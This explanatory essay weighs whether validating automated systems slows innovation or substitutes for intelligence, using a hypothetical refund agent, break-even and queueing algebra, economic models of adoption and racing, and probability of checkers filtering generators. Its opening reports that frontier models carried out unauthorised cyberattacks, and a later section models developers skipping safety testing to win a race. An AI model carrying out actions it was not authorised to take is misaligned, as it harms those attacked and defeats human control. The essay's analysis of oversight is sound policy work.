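# Does validation slow innovation, and does it replace intelligence? Two objections to checking automated systems

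## The two objections and what would count as evidence

Validation means checking whether a system, or one of its outputs, is fit for its intended use. Aircraft makers validate new designs, drug companies new medicines, and software firms new versions of their programs. In 2026, how much validation automated systems need became a political question, especially for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. By December these models were solving complex problems on their own and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). By then, some industry leaders had joined advocacy groups in urging the US Congress to intervene. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already shown lawmakers a draft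 bill that would make testing compulsory.

Requirements to check automated systems face two objections. The speed objection is that checking slows innovation. The usual answer is that checking lets people deploy systems widely and safely. The replacement objection is that a checked system owes its success to the checker, so validation replaces intelligence. The usual answer is that a checker judges outputs and cannot supply the ability to produce them. Each objection covers several claims, some obviously true and some very hard to establish.

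### A refund agent and its checks

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and proposes an action, such as paying back $40, sending a replacement or declining the request. The generator is the part of the system that produces these proposals, in this case a language model. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects them, which could be a few lines of code, a second model or a clerk.

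The shop can check the agent before it goes live or while it works. A release gate is a check that a system or new version must pass before anyone deploys it. For example, the shop might run every new version on 2,000 old complaints and keep it switched off if it pays more than a handful of known fraudsters. A runtime check applies to each output or action while the system is in use, so the checker would review every proposed refund before any money moves. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the agent proposes 100 wrong refunds and 900 right ones in a month, and the checker passes 5 of the wrong ones and blocks 18 of the right ones, the false acceptance rate is 5% and the false rejection rate is 2%.

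In policy debates people use "gate" more loosely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework built around a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could ship if CAISI missed its deadline. The evaluation is therefore a gate only if CAISI has enough staff to finish on time, a criticism the institute itself makes.

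Verification is narrower than validation and means checking whether a system or output meets a stated specification. Suppose the shop's written rules forbid refunds above the price paid, second refunds on the same order, and refunds more than 30 days after the order date. A short program can verify that an agent follows all three rules. But if some goods take five weeks to arrive, an agent that follows the rules will turn away every customer whose late parcel arrived broken. The agent passes verification but fails validation because the specification is flawed.

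Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" in a still narrower sense, to mean scoring a model on held-out data, examples that they kept back from training. The score is useful, but it assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so that the model will work under the conditions in which it learned. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, notes that this assumption is often false in real applications and that performance usually degrades when it is. Its examples include cars that meet new weather or carry a different camera setup. For the shop, a good score on last year's complaints means that the agent would have done well last year. Those complaints don't include a new product with a faulty battery or a fraudster who has since learned which phrases work.

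### The speed objection

The weak form of the speed objection is that checks take time. Every check adds at least a few seconds to lead time, the time from starting or committing a change to having it in use. This is not much of an objection, because a check that catches a fault early may save more time than it takes by reducing rework, the time people spend repairing faults after they thought the work was finished.

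The strong form is that compulsory checks reduce the number of useful systems that reach people over several years. A shop that spends two weeks testing its refund agent has confirmed only the weak form. Confirming the strong form would take evidence that, years later, shops under a testing rule had fewer or worse agents in service than they would have had without the rule.

The most prominent person to hold this view is US President Donald Trump. He has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI and has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). When industry leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, he answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) recorded. He is measuring the lead over China, not the number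 of useful systems that reach people. A rule that delayed both countries by six months would leave that lead unchanged. An opinion piece in the Observer points out that China already requires certain generative AI services to undergo security assessments. People can also oppose a slower pace without opposing checks. The Chinese experts who rejected the American calls for a slowdown argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026).

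The White House's resistance also extends well beyond testing. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 letter, the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill. The bill covered published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights. The letter is good evidence of hostility to state regulation, but it does little to show that officials think testing in particular slows innovation.

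Executives' views are harder to classify. Senator Elizabeth Warren says Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, believes Washington should not regulate his business in any meaningful way, but that is an opponent's paraphrase. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI lab Cohere, objected to the September proposals for outside evaluators and common standards. He argued in AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* that a handful of powerful labs in one country would end up writing the rules. A fast check would not answer that objection, because it is about power.

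The clearest admissions that checking has drawbacks come from people who want more of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his followers that progress should be slower than it could be, because "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Altman thinks these interventions are well worth it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, granting that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to weigh the trade-offs.

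He also supplies the best argument for the strong form, though he applies it to medicines. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, he writes, partly because regulators designed the process on the assumption that candidates often fail or do harm. If AI produces many more candidates, and better ones, they will arrive faster than the process can expand to review them, and a backlog will form. In the same essay, Amodei asks for mandatory third-party testing of frontier models, with government power to block a release, as in aviation. These positions are consistent because he thinks the danger from an unchecked frontier model justifies the delay, while much of the present scrutiny of AI-designed drugs does not. But the backlog is a forecast, and it depends on a large increase in good candidates that has not yet happened.

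On the other side, the claim that testing enables adoption rests mostly on analogy. The Observer piece recalls the phrase "enterprise grade", which software companies used for products tested and hardened enough for large organisations to deploy at scale with confidence. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to AP that the AI industry measure success as airlines do, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. Airlines show that strict checks and mass use can coexist, but they don't show that the checks caused the mass use. Neither comparison includes a count of customers who bought a tested system and would have refused an untested one. The Observer piece also leaves open whether the United States can write rigorous rules without creating a bureaucracy that shuts out smaller companies.

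### Four speeds

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "slow". AI development has at least four speeds, and a check can lower one while raising another. They are the speeds of research (how fast people find new methods), training (how fast developers turn those methods into new models), release (how soon a finished model becomes available to users) and adoption (how fast people and firms start using it for real work).

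Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes measures Anthropic took in November 2026 that slow capability research but need not slow safety research. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first large stage of training, from November to January 2027 to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, that is, how well its behaviour follows the developers' intentions. It will wait longer if the improvements look insufficient in January. Small-scale research continued meanwhile. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training ends, during which its staff will not use a new frontier model for research into more capable successors. They may use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed that internal use is safe.

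The Observer piece proposes checking systems at release and leaving research alone. Although checking and research are easy to separate in principle, in practice they share staff. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving over 100 more. Their earlier work will now be delayed, even if no rule restricts research.

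Testing is also easy to confuse with deliberately slowing AI progress, because the same people often propose both. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Slowing is the purpose of his proposal, whereas a shop that tests its refund agent wants the agent in service as soon as it works and sees each day of testing as an unwanted delay. Evidence that pacing slows AI progress would therefore be of little help in judging whether ordinary validation does.

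The refund agent shows how checking can affect the speeds of research, release and adoption differently. A release gate delays version 2 by two weeks. Research isn't delayed, because the developers carry on with version 3, and the cases that version 2 failed become training examples, which may shorten the next round of training. The finance director had capped the agent at $20 per refund while nobody checked its work. With a runtime check in place, she raises the cap to $200, and the agent handles far more of the shop's refunds. Measuring only the release time would suggest that checking had slowed the shop down, even though a count of automated refunds after a year might show the opposite. The director may never raise the cap, in which case the shop gets fewer errors in return for the two-week delay but doesn't use the agent more widely.

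### The replacement objection

The replacement objection has no standard source, and none of the officials and executives above has raised it. Its possible meanings are best considered separately.

The objection that validation replaces intelligence may mean that the checker is mainly responsible for the system's results. The weak version is that a checker improves the results of the whole system, which is true of any checker worth having. The strong version is that the generator hardly matters, and almost any generator would do as well behind the same checker. The standard reply, that a checker cannot supply the ability to produce answers, holds only for a checker that just accepts or rejects. A clerk who rewrites half of the agent's proposals has become a second generator and deserves part of the credit.

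The other objection is that hand-written rules replace learned ability. In the weak version, rules sometimes block good outputs, which only means that their false rejection rate is above zero. In the strong version, a team that relies on rules ends up with a less capable system than a team that lets its model learn.

Here the objection comes closest to a published argument, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. *The Bitter Lesson* draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that make use of growing computation work best in the end, by a large margin. His evidence is historical. In chess, programs based on massive search beat those built on human understanding of the game, and the same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-built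 knowledge of words and phonemes, and computer vision followed the same pattern. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then reaches a plateau and even holds back progress, until a rival approach based on search and learning breaks through. Part of the reason is that working on one approach leaves less time for the other.

The essay's argument concerns what researchers build into the generator. Sutton warns against rules like one that tells the refund agent how to read an angry email. His argument doesn't apply to a rule that stops any refund above the price paid, since the agent can still read emails however it has learned to. Search also depends on evaluating candidates, as Sutton had pointed out in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). The chess computer Deep Blue scored its possible moves by searching ahead, so it could evaluate them itself,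 whereas programs full of hand-written advice about moves grew brittle as the rules interacted. From this he derived a "Verification Principle", which states that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself.

The word "itself" gives the replacement objection its most respectable form. Sutton argued that if people have to find the errors, a system can never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his colleague Khurram Javed makes a similar point about training data, saying that human experts are the bottleneck as long as they must decide which synthetic data is good. On this view, a human checker limits what the agent can do more than it takes credit away from the agent. If a shop's clerk can review 300 refunds a day, its agent can issue at most 300 a day.

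Sutton has also made an objection close to the complaint about credit. In another note from November 2001, he objected to systems that work well mainly because their designers had an insight into a particular problem, since for AI "it matters how the system was made" (Sutton, 2001). But he was objecting to reliance on the designer's insight, and he set aside the approach's merits as engineering. For a shop that wants correct refunds, those merits matter most. He also told Sequoia Capital that human knowledge and learning need not conflict, though in practice they have.

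Finally, the objection may mean that a capable enough system needs no checking. Such a system plausibly needs less, and a shop whose agent has made no serious error in a year could reasonably move from checking every refund to checking a sample. But it is hard to argue that the agent needs no checking at all, because the shop learned of its clean record by checking. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, also told AP that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful. Her institute has a stake in that conclusion, but if she is right, checking will get harder as systems approach the point where critics expect it to be unnecessary.

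### What each kind of evidence can show

A researcher can use a mathematical model to show what is possible, for instance that a release gate saves more time than it takes under certain assumptions. Only measurement can show whether a given organization meets those assumptions. A proof that a checker can or cannot raise a system's success rate also depends on assumptions that have to be checked against the actual system.

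Experiments isolate causes. The shop could run one agent with and without its checker on the same complaints, then put a much weaker agent behind the same checker. If the results hardly changed with the weaker agent, that would strongly support the claim that the checker is mainly responsible for them. But experiments usually last hours or weeks, while the strong speed objection concerns effects over years.

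Evidence on a large scale and over long periods has to come from records such as code repositories, registers of approved devices and accident reports. Their weakness is that organisations that check more also differ in other ways, such as their size or the danger of what they make, so a difference in speed may have little to do with the checks. Records also omit the evidence most relevant to the strong speed objection, since no register lists the products that a company never began because approval looked too slow.

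Surveys measure opinion. A developer's report that reviews hold her up is good evidence about her frustration, but only indirect evidence about her lead time. Case reports describe how a particular check caught or missed a fault, who waited, and for how long. A single well-documented case can show that something happens, but estimating how often it happens would take many more cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

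## When checking costs time and when it saves time: the models

Whether a check slows a team down depends mostly on how often the team makes mistakes and how much longer a mistake takes to fix after release than before. Simple algebra turns this into a condition that a team can test with its own figures.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a team takes B days to build each new version of a product. A share p of the versions contain a fault, and a fault takes L days to repair after release. Without a check, the average version takes B + p·L days to build and repair.

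Now the team adds a check that takes t days. The check catches a share d of the faults, and the team can repair these in r days because the version is not yet in use. The other faults slip through and still take L days each. The check also raises false alarms: it turns away a share f of the sound versions, and each false alarm wastes w days. The average time becomes

B + t + (1 − p)·f·w + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L

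The check saves time if this total is smaller than B + p·L. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves the break-even condition:

t + (1 − p)·f·w < p·d·(L − r)

The left side is the time the check uses up, and the right side is the time it saves by catching faults early. Here f is the false rejection rate, and d is one minus the false acceptance rate.

In this example, a build takes 5 days and a check takes 1 day. One version in five has a fault, the check catches three quarters of the faults, an early repair takes 2 days, and there are no false alarms. The table shows the averages for two late repair times.

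| Average days | Late repair takes 8 days | Late repair takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Until release, no check | 5 | 5 |
| Until release, with check | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Including late repairs, no check | 6.6 | 9 |
| Including late repairs, with check | 6.7 | 7.3 |

The check starts to save time once late repairs take more than about 8.7 days. It always lengthens the time until release, but with 20-day repairs it shortens the total time. As with the refund agent, whether the check saves time depends on what people count. These figures are invented, but studies of software teams have tried to measure how much longer late repairs really take.

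The build time B does not appear in the condition, so if a coding agent does the five days' work in half a day and makes mistakes as often, the check saves as much time as before. With 20-day repairs, it lowers the average from 4.5 days to 2.8, the same saving of 1.7 days. The check will feel slower, however, because the day it takes is now 56% of the time until release, up from 16%.

Whether a check saves time depends heavily on the fault rate. After the first check, 5% of versions are still faulty. A second, equally good check would take a day and save 0.05 × 0.75 × 18 days, or about 0.7 of a day, so it would lose time even with 20-day repairs. Similarly, if only 5% of a team's versions were faulty to begin with, its first check would lose time. So as a system becomes more reliable, the time saved on repairs becomes a weaker reason to check it, though there may be other reasons.

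### Waiting for a reviewer

So far t has been a fixed number, but when a person does the checking, much of t can be waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes changes in order, and both the arrivals and the length of each review vary at random. The mean time a change spends in review, including the wait, is then

1/(capacity − arrivals)

A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8 will return each one after half a day on average. If the number arriving rises by less than a fifth, to 9.5 a day, the average becomes four times as long, 2 days, although reading each change still takes only a tenth of a day. If 10 arrive each day, the queue grows without limit.

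These waits can turn a check that saves time into one that loses it. In the example with 8-day repairs, the check saves 0.9 of a day in repairs, so it saves time overall if review takes half a day but not if it takes two days. With 20-day repairs, it saves 2.7 days, so even a two-day review is worthwhile. Rejected changes lengthen the queue because they have to be reviewed again. If 15% of changes need a second review, 8 new changes a day become 9.2 reviews, and each review takes 1.25 days instead of half a day.

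Randomness drives this result. If changes arrived at even intervals and each took the same time to read, a queue would form only once the reviewer had no spare capacity. Spare capacity also has a large effect. With 9.5 changes arriving a day, raising capacity from 10 reviews a day to 12 cuts the average time in review from 2 days to 0.4. A manager who sees work stuck in review may therefore need another reviewer more than a lighter rule.

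### Does every layer make work ten times slower?

Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale and blogs as apenwarr, makes a much stronger claim in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026). He says a simple bug fix takes 30 minutes to write, but five hours if the colleague at the next desk reviews it. The fix takes about a week if a team of architects must first approve a design document, and three months if another team has to schedule it. These figures measure elapsed time, nearly all of it spent waiting. Pennarun offers the factor of ten as an old rule of thumb and says he knows of no theoretical basis for it.

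The queue can explain the first factor of ten. When the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, a change spends ten times as long in review as the review itself takes. If the 30-minute fix also takes 30 minutes to read, it spends five hours in review, as in Pennarun's example.

The later factors are harder to explain. A second, equally busy reviewer would add another five hours, bringing the total to about ten and a half, but the rule requires fifty. To add that much delay to a half-hour task, the second reviewer would have to be busy about 99% of the time. Or the architects might have far more to read, or meet only once a week. All of this happens in real companies, but it results from how they run their reviews, and a company could add a layer of review without any of this. When another team finds room in its calendar, it is deciding what to work on, not checking the work.

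Review also adds proportionally less time to larger jobs. Five hours of review is ten times as long as a 30-minute fix but only an eighth as long as a five-day build. Pennarun answers that reviewers can't take in a big project at once, so the team has to split it into pieces, each with its own five-hour review. He adds that someone eventually asks for the missing design document.

His point about AI holds up better than the rule. If Anthropic's Claude writes the fix in 3 minutes instead of 30, the colleague still takes five hours, and the fix arrives less than 10% sooner. If everyone on the team uses Claude and sends more changes to the same colleague, the queue lengthens and fixes may arrive later than before.

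Pennarun concludes that teams can go faster in the long run only with fewer reviews, but he warns against dropping reviews without replacing them. He draws on W. E. Deming, whose ideas about quality took hold in Japanese car factories. Toyota abolished its separate inspection phase and gave every worker a button to stop the line. American manufacturers installed the same buttons, but nobody pressed them because workers feared losing their jobs. Pennarun therefore puts trust first. He also wants small teams that deliver reliable components to each other, and reviewers who try to make each kind of comment unnecessary. For example, a program that formats code automatically ended many arguments about spacing.

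Pennarun wants to lower p, the fault rate in the break-even condition, so that reviewers have less to catch. But much of his remedy is still checking. A worker who stops the line has just checked a car. That check takes almost no time and happens at the point where the fault is easiest to repair.

Pennarun also gives a reason to distrust calculations like the ones above. Two inspections that each catch 90% of defects should leave only 1%. In practice, he argues, each team of inspectors relaxes because the other is also checking, and the builders relax because both are, so the check raises the fault rate. In the example with 20-day repairs, the fault rate would have to rise from 20% to more than 46% before the check took more time than it saved. Pennarun draws on experience and gives no measurements, so his post doesn't show whether carelessness ever raises the rate that far.

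### When someone else pays for the fault

The break-even condition assumes that whoever skips the check also bears the burden of the late repair. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider an economy where AI agents do most of the work and this assumption is often false. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

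They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as these grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to show, divided by the expert's experience. That time ranges from milliseconds, when a program fails to compile, to years, when a venture capitalist backs the wrong company. More computing power does not lower the cost to verify. If an agent produces a piece of work for $50 and an expert needs two hours at $100 an hour to check it, checking makes up 80% of the total cost. If the agent's price falls to $5, checking makes up 98%, and skipping it looks far more tempting.

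The cost to verify may also rise. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and agents are taking over that work. In the model, the long-run stock of experience is proportional to the hours people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If those hours halve, experience eventually halves too, and the cost to verify doubles if the wage stays the same.

Some tasks will then be cheap for agents to do but too expensive for firms to verify. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will hand these tasks to agents without checking the work, rather than leave them to people, which would stall the growth of automation. They argue that this choice is "privately rational" because the firm keeps the savings, while much of the harm falls on other people or appears years later.

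A clerk can review 300 refunds a day, and the refund agent can decide 3,000. The shop could hire nine more clerks, check one case in ten, or let the agent act alone. It loses money when the agent pays a fraudster, so it has good reason to check large payments. But if the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, the customer bears the loss and the shop may never hear of it, so a shop that considers only its own costs will check payments and not refusals.

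The prediction depends on who pays, which the paper largely assumes rather than derives. In the core model, firms use agents for a task whenever agents are cheaper than people, whatever it costs to verify the work, and the budget for checking is taken as given. Catalini and colleagues do expect firms to set larger budgets where failure is expensive for them, as in health care, finance and defence, so they want stricter liability elsewhere. Firms also sometimes hold back without a legal duty, as Anthropic did when it postponed its training run.

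A second assumption makes human time the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues count any check that a machine can score, such as an automated test of code, as ordinary work, which leaves human judgement as the only scarce kind of verification. They doubt that AI can make up for this scarcity, because an AI checker is likely to share the blind spots of the agent it checks. They accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

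If they are right, the speed objection is backwards for a large part of the economy. Only verified work adds to output in their model, so a firm that learns to check more efficiently gets more from the same agents. But this too is an assumption, and it favors checking, because an unchecked refund that happens to be correct still puts money in the customer's account.

### Harm that nobody can repair

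In the break-even condition, every repair is finished after L days, although some harm can't be repaired. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but it can't take back customers' addresses once the agent has leaked them.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to do lasting harm. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. There may be a disaster ahead, in which the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. If it comes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the version they use for their numerical example, a sector should switch when

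Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket contains a stuck sector's losses, which are the old output it can no longer return to and the damage in excess of the new output. The parameter δ measures damage as a multiple of output. The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which society marks down future output.

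Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors would be stuck, and damage would be one to five times output. With the old technology growing at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology and never stops. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8% has a present value of 500 times its first-year amount. When the damage is smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth calls for faster adoption instead.

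The long delays also depend heavily on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good. With growth of 2.6%, the new one is only about 6% better after ten years, so society gives up little by waiting. If the new technology were already twice as good as the old one, society would lose far more by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are.

Their case for regulation depends less on these numbers. If firms bear only part of the damage, they adopt too early, and the first sectors to adopt may do the most harm to others. One of their remedies is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and leave the rest free to use it. This supports strict release gates where harm would be large and permanent, but gives little reason to make them equally strict everywhere.

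### What delay costs, and what only use can teach

Delaying a technology postpones its benefits and may also postpone learning about its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He considers a regulator who learns about harms only when people use the technology, and finds that learning through use generally favours faster adoption.

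A small example similar to his model shows why. A technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 4 in each period of use. One period of either full use or laboratory tests reveals whether it is harmful. Without discounting, the average payoffs over both periods are as follows.

| Policy | 30% chance of harm | 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test for one period, then decide | 0.7 | 0.9 |
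| Use at once, withdraw if harmful | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Use at once, withdrawal impossible | −0.4 | 1.2 |

With a 30% chance of harm, testing first is best, and it matters most when nobody can withdraw the technology. With a 10% chance, testing first loses more than it gains, even if withdrawal is impossible. If laboratory tests revealed nothing, a regulator facing a 30% chance of harm would do better to allow the technology and watch it closely, provided that withdrawal was possible.

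So a great deal depends on whether tests can find the harm. Gans thinks they can when laboratory conditions match those in use, as with drugs or building materials. He is more doubtful when the effects depend on how people respond, as with the refund shop's fraudsters.

In a separate working paper, Gans also finds that liability and similar rules that apply after the event do better than advance restrictions "in many scenarios". But his 2024 paper cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Replacing pre-release checks with the threat of a lawsuit may therefore move the slowdown to the point when companies decide what to invent.

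In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) put both kinds of learning into one model. Waiting delays the gains, and expanding use may do irreversible damage. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may gain more than society does from success or suffer less from failure. They prove that a regulator who wants the best worst-case result should set an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in. The model implies that society is no worse off if the firm goes slower than the cap, because the firm will be holding back in case bad news arrives.

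The shop's finance director did something similar when she capped the agent at $20 per refund and then raised the cap to $200. A cap like this is a check that lets people use a system while they learn about it, so it avoids much of the delay of a gate that blocks all use until checking is finished. But the proof depends on the worst-case standard. A regulator who was content to do well on average and had good estimates of the risks might choose another policy.

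### Racing a competitor

A developer with a rival has a further reason to skip checks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team will skimp on safety precautions if that helps it finish first.

In an invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100, which goes to the first to finish. If both test their systems, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one tests, the other wins. A winner that skipped testing has a 20% chance of causing an accident, in which case each developer loses 100.

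| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| You test | 50 | −20 |
| You skip testing | 80 | 30 |

The figures are your average payoff. You gain by skipping the tests whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so you both skip them and get 30 each, when you would have got 50 each if both had tested. These figures don't include the harm to everyone else.

This explains how a developer can sincerely ask for compulsory testing and still test less than it would like until the rule takes effect. If a rule binds both developers, each gains 20, but if it binds only one, that developer falls from 30 to −20. The White House's worry about China concerns the second case.

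According to *Racing to the precipice*, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the other teams can also increase it, probably because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that taking more risk could put it ahead.

All of this depends on a large prize for finishing first. Under the break-even condition, a check was worth having if it reduced the total time, including repairs. In a race, a developer that releases on day 5 and then spends weeks on repairs can still beat one that releases on day 6.3. Most products don't offer such a prize. If the shop's competitor launches its refund agent a week earlier, the shop still has its customers, and some of the competitor's customers may leave if the agent turns them away unfairly. The case for racing is strongest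 for frontier models, where developers expect an early lead to last.

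## What a checker can add to a system's ability: the theory

The strong version of the replacement objection is that almost any generator would do as well with the same checker. Simple probability shows when this is nearly true and when it is badly wrong.

### A perfect checker

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. The generator gets up to k attempts at a problem, and each attempt has the same chance p of being right, whatever happened on the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

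1 − (1 − p)^k

A generator that is right 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one right answer in 20 independent attempts. A checker that reliably recognizes right answers therefore raises the system's success rate from 10% to 88%, even though it writes none of the answers. If the generator is never right, more attempts don't help, because the checker has no right answer to accept.

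The average number of attempts until the first success is 1/p, which grows quickly as the generator gets worse.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Average attempts until a success | Attempts for an 88% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 210 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 2,100 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | about 2.1 million |

If each attempt costs 5 cents to make and check, a right answer costs 50 cents on average with the best of these generators and $50,000 with the worst, so a perfect checker can make up for a weak generator only when attempts are very cheap.

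The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the generator. If the generator is instead right 20% of the time on half the problems and never right on the other half, its average is still 10%, but 20 attempts solve only 49% of the problems. More attempts can't raise that above 50%.

### A checker that makes mistakes

Now suppose the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 5% and its false acceptance rate is 10%. The share of accepted answers that are right is

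0.95p / (0.95p + 0.10(1 − p))

If the generator is right 10% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 95 of the right answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so about 51% of the accepted answers are right. A generator that is right 1% of the time has to produce 10,000 answers to get 100 right ones. The checker again accepts 95 of these, but it also accepts 990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

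| Share of all answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 |
| 10% | 51% | 41 |
| 25% | 76% | 51 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The same checker helps most when the generator is right about a quarter of the time. A much weaker generator produces too many wrong answers for the checker to filter out, and a much stronger one makes few errors for it to catch.

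Extra attempts don't solve this problem. If the refund shop acts on the first proposal that the checker accepts, an agent that is right 10% of the time will get at most 51% of cases right, however many attempts it has. With a perfect checker, the figure would approach 100%.

A stricter checker could make 90% of accepted answers right if its false acceptance rate fell to about 1.2% with the 10% generator, or about 0.1% with the 1% generator. Adding a second checker with the same error rates would raise the share of the 10% generator's accepted answers that are right from 51% to 91%, but only if the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated. Two AI checkers that learned from similar data may well miss the same errors.

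### When checking is easier than finding

All this assumes that people can build a good checker for a task that is hard for the generator. Often they can, because recognising a right answer takes less work than producing one. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trial division requires trying 24 primes, from 2 to 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A laptop can multiply two well-chosen 400-digit primes in well under a second, but no known method could recover them from the product in a human lifetime on today's computers.

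Multiplication also doesn't reveal what the factors are, so a student who factors a large number has done something that the checker could not do. By contrast, a teacher who marks an exam with an answer key could read out the answers, so a student who guesses until the teacher nods has shown very little ability.

Formal proofs have the same advantage. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq mechanically checks every step of a proof. People find such proofs tedious and expensive to write, but Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, suggests that an AI system could write them, since the proof assistant would reject any that were wrong. He thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a bug in the proof assistant. For example, while working for Amazon's drone programme, he looked into formally verified software for avoiding collisions. Its guarantee held only if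 two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

People often have no complete specification to check a learned system against. Engineers use machine learning partly because they can't program the function they want, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues note in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). For a system that detects objects in images, engineers can at least set a maximum error rate. For one that controls a machine, they have to translate their requirements into numerical rewards, and they may leave something out.

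Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for such systems. Traditional verification already struggles with several thousand lines of code, and modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. They propose statistical guarantees instead, based on how often a system fails, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. But counting failures requires knowing the right answer for each input.

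For some questions, nobody knows the right answer yet or has a quick and accurate way to check a proposed one, so a checker can't replace a capable generator. A referee may find an arithmetical error in a research paper in an afternoon, but learning whether the main result holds can mean repeating the whole experiment. If a treatment is supposed to help patients live another 20 years, a direct check takes 20 years. Doctors instead measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and accept that it may mislead them.

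### Design without foresight

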